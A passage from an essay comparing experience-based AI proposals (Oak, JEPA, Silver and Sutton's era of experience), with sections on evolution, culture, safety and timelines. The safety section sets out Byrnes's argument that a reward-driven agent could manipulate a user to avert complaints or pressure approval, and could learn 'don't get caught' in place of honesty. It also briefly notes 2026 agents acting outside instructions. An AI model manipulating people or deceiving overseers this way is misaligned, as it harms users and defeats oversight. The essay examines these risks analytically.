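Speakers on the podcast TalkRL agreed that an intelligent agent probably needs many of these abilities, but doubted whether designers should build them in. A sufficiently capable learner might develop planning and subtasks by itself if they were useful. This objection is close to Sutton's own argument in "The Bitter Lesson". He could answer that Oak builds in only a procedure for making abstractions and learns the abstractions themselves from experience. An experiment comparing Oak with a simpler system that had the same computing power could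 settle the question. For now, Oak is mostly a plan that draws on many separate pieces of research.

### Learning by watching

Yann LeCun also thinks text is the wrong foundation, but he would have a system learn much of what it knows by watching. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), learns from video and other sensory data. A video generator has to predict every pixel, including the flutter of each leaf behind a moving car. JEPA first compresses what it sees into a short list of numbers and then predicts only the next list:

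loss = (predicted list − actual list)²

The leaves are unpredictable and don't affect where the car goes, so a good compression omits them. A network could minimize the loss by turning every scene into the same list, which would be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the scene. Training needs an extra safeguard to prevent this.

Unlike a system that learns by acting, one that learns from video doesn't risk breaking things or have to find its first success by chance. But video doesn't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A system that had only seen umbrellas open in the rain could conclude that opening one makes it rain. LeCun therefore adds a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and generalises to new situations. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move particular objects on command without having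 seen those objects before.

LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build models that predict the effects of actions. He hopes they will eventually handle physical movement and also goals such as entering a new market, which would be a big step from moving objects on a table.

LeCun's approach doesn't rely on text, but it still relies on human data, since people film most of the videos and appear in many of them. It keeps an easy first stage of learning from recordings, which Silver's plan would give up. That makes LeCun's approach less radical and probably easier to test soon.

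### Did evolution do the pretraining?

Supporters of learning from experience often point out that animals learn without text from the internet. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replies that animals are born with abilities that evolved. A zebra can run soon after birth, long before it could have learned to by trial and error, because evolution has already provided most of that ability. He regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. The Next Web reports that he describes LLMs as ghosts distilled from human writing, and he considers them a legitimate path to intelligence.

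Some of Silver's investors draw the opposite lesson from evolution. *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, by Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues, presents evolution as the precedent for learning without imitation. Evolution had no existing intelligence to copy, only agents that acted in the world and survived or didn't. This shows that such learning is possible. But evolution took more than three billion years and used every organism that ever lived, so it gives us little evidence about whether a company could repeat the process.

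The size of the genome limits Karpathy's analogy. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes. So evolution must have supplied something much more compact than the store of facts an LLM gets from pretraining, such as reflexes, drives, a well-designed body and good rules for learning.

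Karpathy's objection still applies in a different form, because something short, such as a 20-character password, can be very hard to find. Ineffable would have to design the equivalent of those inherited rules or search for them by computer. Oh's machine-discovered learning rule is a start on such a search, though that search used games that people had made.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may not be better than machines at learning in general, only at "learning the things that are relevant in the human world". Babies, for example, prefer to look at face-like patterns within minutes of birth. A machine without such biases might be slow to understand people but have no disadvantage with protein folding. If so, the lack of these evolved biases would hurt a superlearner most in social skills, which a general system also needs.

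### One learner against a whole culture

Huang and Lin think a superlearner could rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology, and then go beyond them. No single person developed any of these. Language needs at least two speakers, and science needs people who record results, criticise one another and train successors.

If that collective effort involved a million scientists who each worked 2,000 hours a year for 50 years, it would total 100 billion hours, about 20,000 times as many as 4.9 million one-hour trials. Computers have some advantages over scientists, since they can run many learners at once, copy what one has learned directly into another, and work day and night. A population of agents that needed to cooperate might also invent a language. Ineffable could therefore avoid building a lone learner, though a population would need even more experience.

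Some knowledge would remain out of reach no matter how many agents there were. An agent with good instruments could rediscover the law of gravity, because physics is the same for everyone, but not what English speakers call a dog, which color of light drivers stop at, or who wrote *Hamlet*. These facts depend on what people happened to do, and no computation can recover them if the learner's data don't contain them. So the claim that a superlearner would discover *all* knowledge from its own experience can be true only if that experience includes people or their writing.

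Silver could allow this by letting the agent meet people after it had learned to learn. It might then pick up English from the people around it, or choose to read the books in a library. Both would be ordinary experience by the standard of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. But the reading would also be learning from human text, so Silver's disagreement with the LLM developers would be about whether an agent should read first or act first.

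### Would people be able to understand and control it?

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained on experience would carry extra risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and systems that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. The Jacobian lens, for example, couldn't work on a system that has never learned words.

Researchers would still have tools that don't depend on English. They found a representation of the board inside a network trained only on Othello moves. But they could search for it because they already knew what a board was. If a superlearner invented a concept people had never thought of, researchers wouldn't know what to look for.

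Marblestone thinks LLMs have a safety advantage because they absorb roughly normal human values from what people write. He told Transformer that we may have "dodged a bullet" by building on them first. The agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026 show that this advantage has limits. It may also shrink as developers add more RL to LLMs.

Silver and Sutton reply to such worries that experience could make an agent safer, because it could notice when its behaviour distressed people and adjust. If someone had mistakenly told it to make as many paperclips as possible, the reward network could respond to people's concern before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this doesn't guarantee safety.

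Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to this plan in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that future AI may have more in common with MuZero than with LLMs, but he "strenuously" disagrees that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such a system obey people or care about them.

In the fitness example, the correction worked because the user noticed that he was tired and said so. An agent that planned further ahead could predict that a complaint would change its reward. It might then score higher on its current reward if it prevented the complaint, for example by persuading him that exhaustion is a sign of progress. Making his approval part of the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could then get more reward by pressuring him to approve.

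A defender can answer that a young agent would be bad at manipulation, so people would catch and penalise its clumsy attempts, and it would learn to be honest before it became powerful. But as long as people caught every attempt at deception, an agent that had learned "don't deceive people" would behave the same way as one that had learned "don't get caught". The training data therefore couldn't show which rule an agent had learned, and the difference would appear only once it could deceive people without being caught.

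Byrnes thinks only some kinds of cheating raise this difficulty. In the discussion below his post, he expects ordinary debugging to keep working for models like OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model. He argues that if training can teach such a model that correct answers are good, it can also teach it that flagrant lying is bad. He worries about later systems in which RL plays a much larger part, which are the systems Silver and Sutton want.

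Sutton is far more relaxed. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told an audience in Singapore that superintelligent AI would be an "unalloyed good" and that many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control. He would rather change AIs' environment so that cooperation is natural for them. This is a serious suggestion for agents that learn from their surroundings. But an agent that cooperates because of its environment will do so only while it benefits, and a system much more powerful than everyone else might not need to cooperate.

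### Several decades, or five to ten years?

In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton call the transition to the era of experience "imminent" and say today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for it. Two months later, Sutton told an audience in Singapore that creating superintelligent agents would take several decades, and that agents able to design and replicate things without prompting would take longer. He said most existing RL algorithms couldn't yet learn continually or learn how to learn. These statements are compatible if the era begins long before it produces superintelligent agents.

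Oak Lab, his company with Javed, has a nearer goal. Within five to ten years, it wants to build a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* adds that this mind should stay coherent as it learns. Even apart from the unsolved problem of learning, the power target is very ambitious. At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, the full memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips. Together those chips can draw 17,500 watts, nearly 900 times the target.
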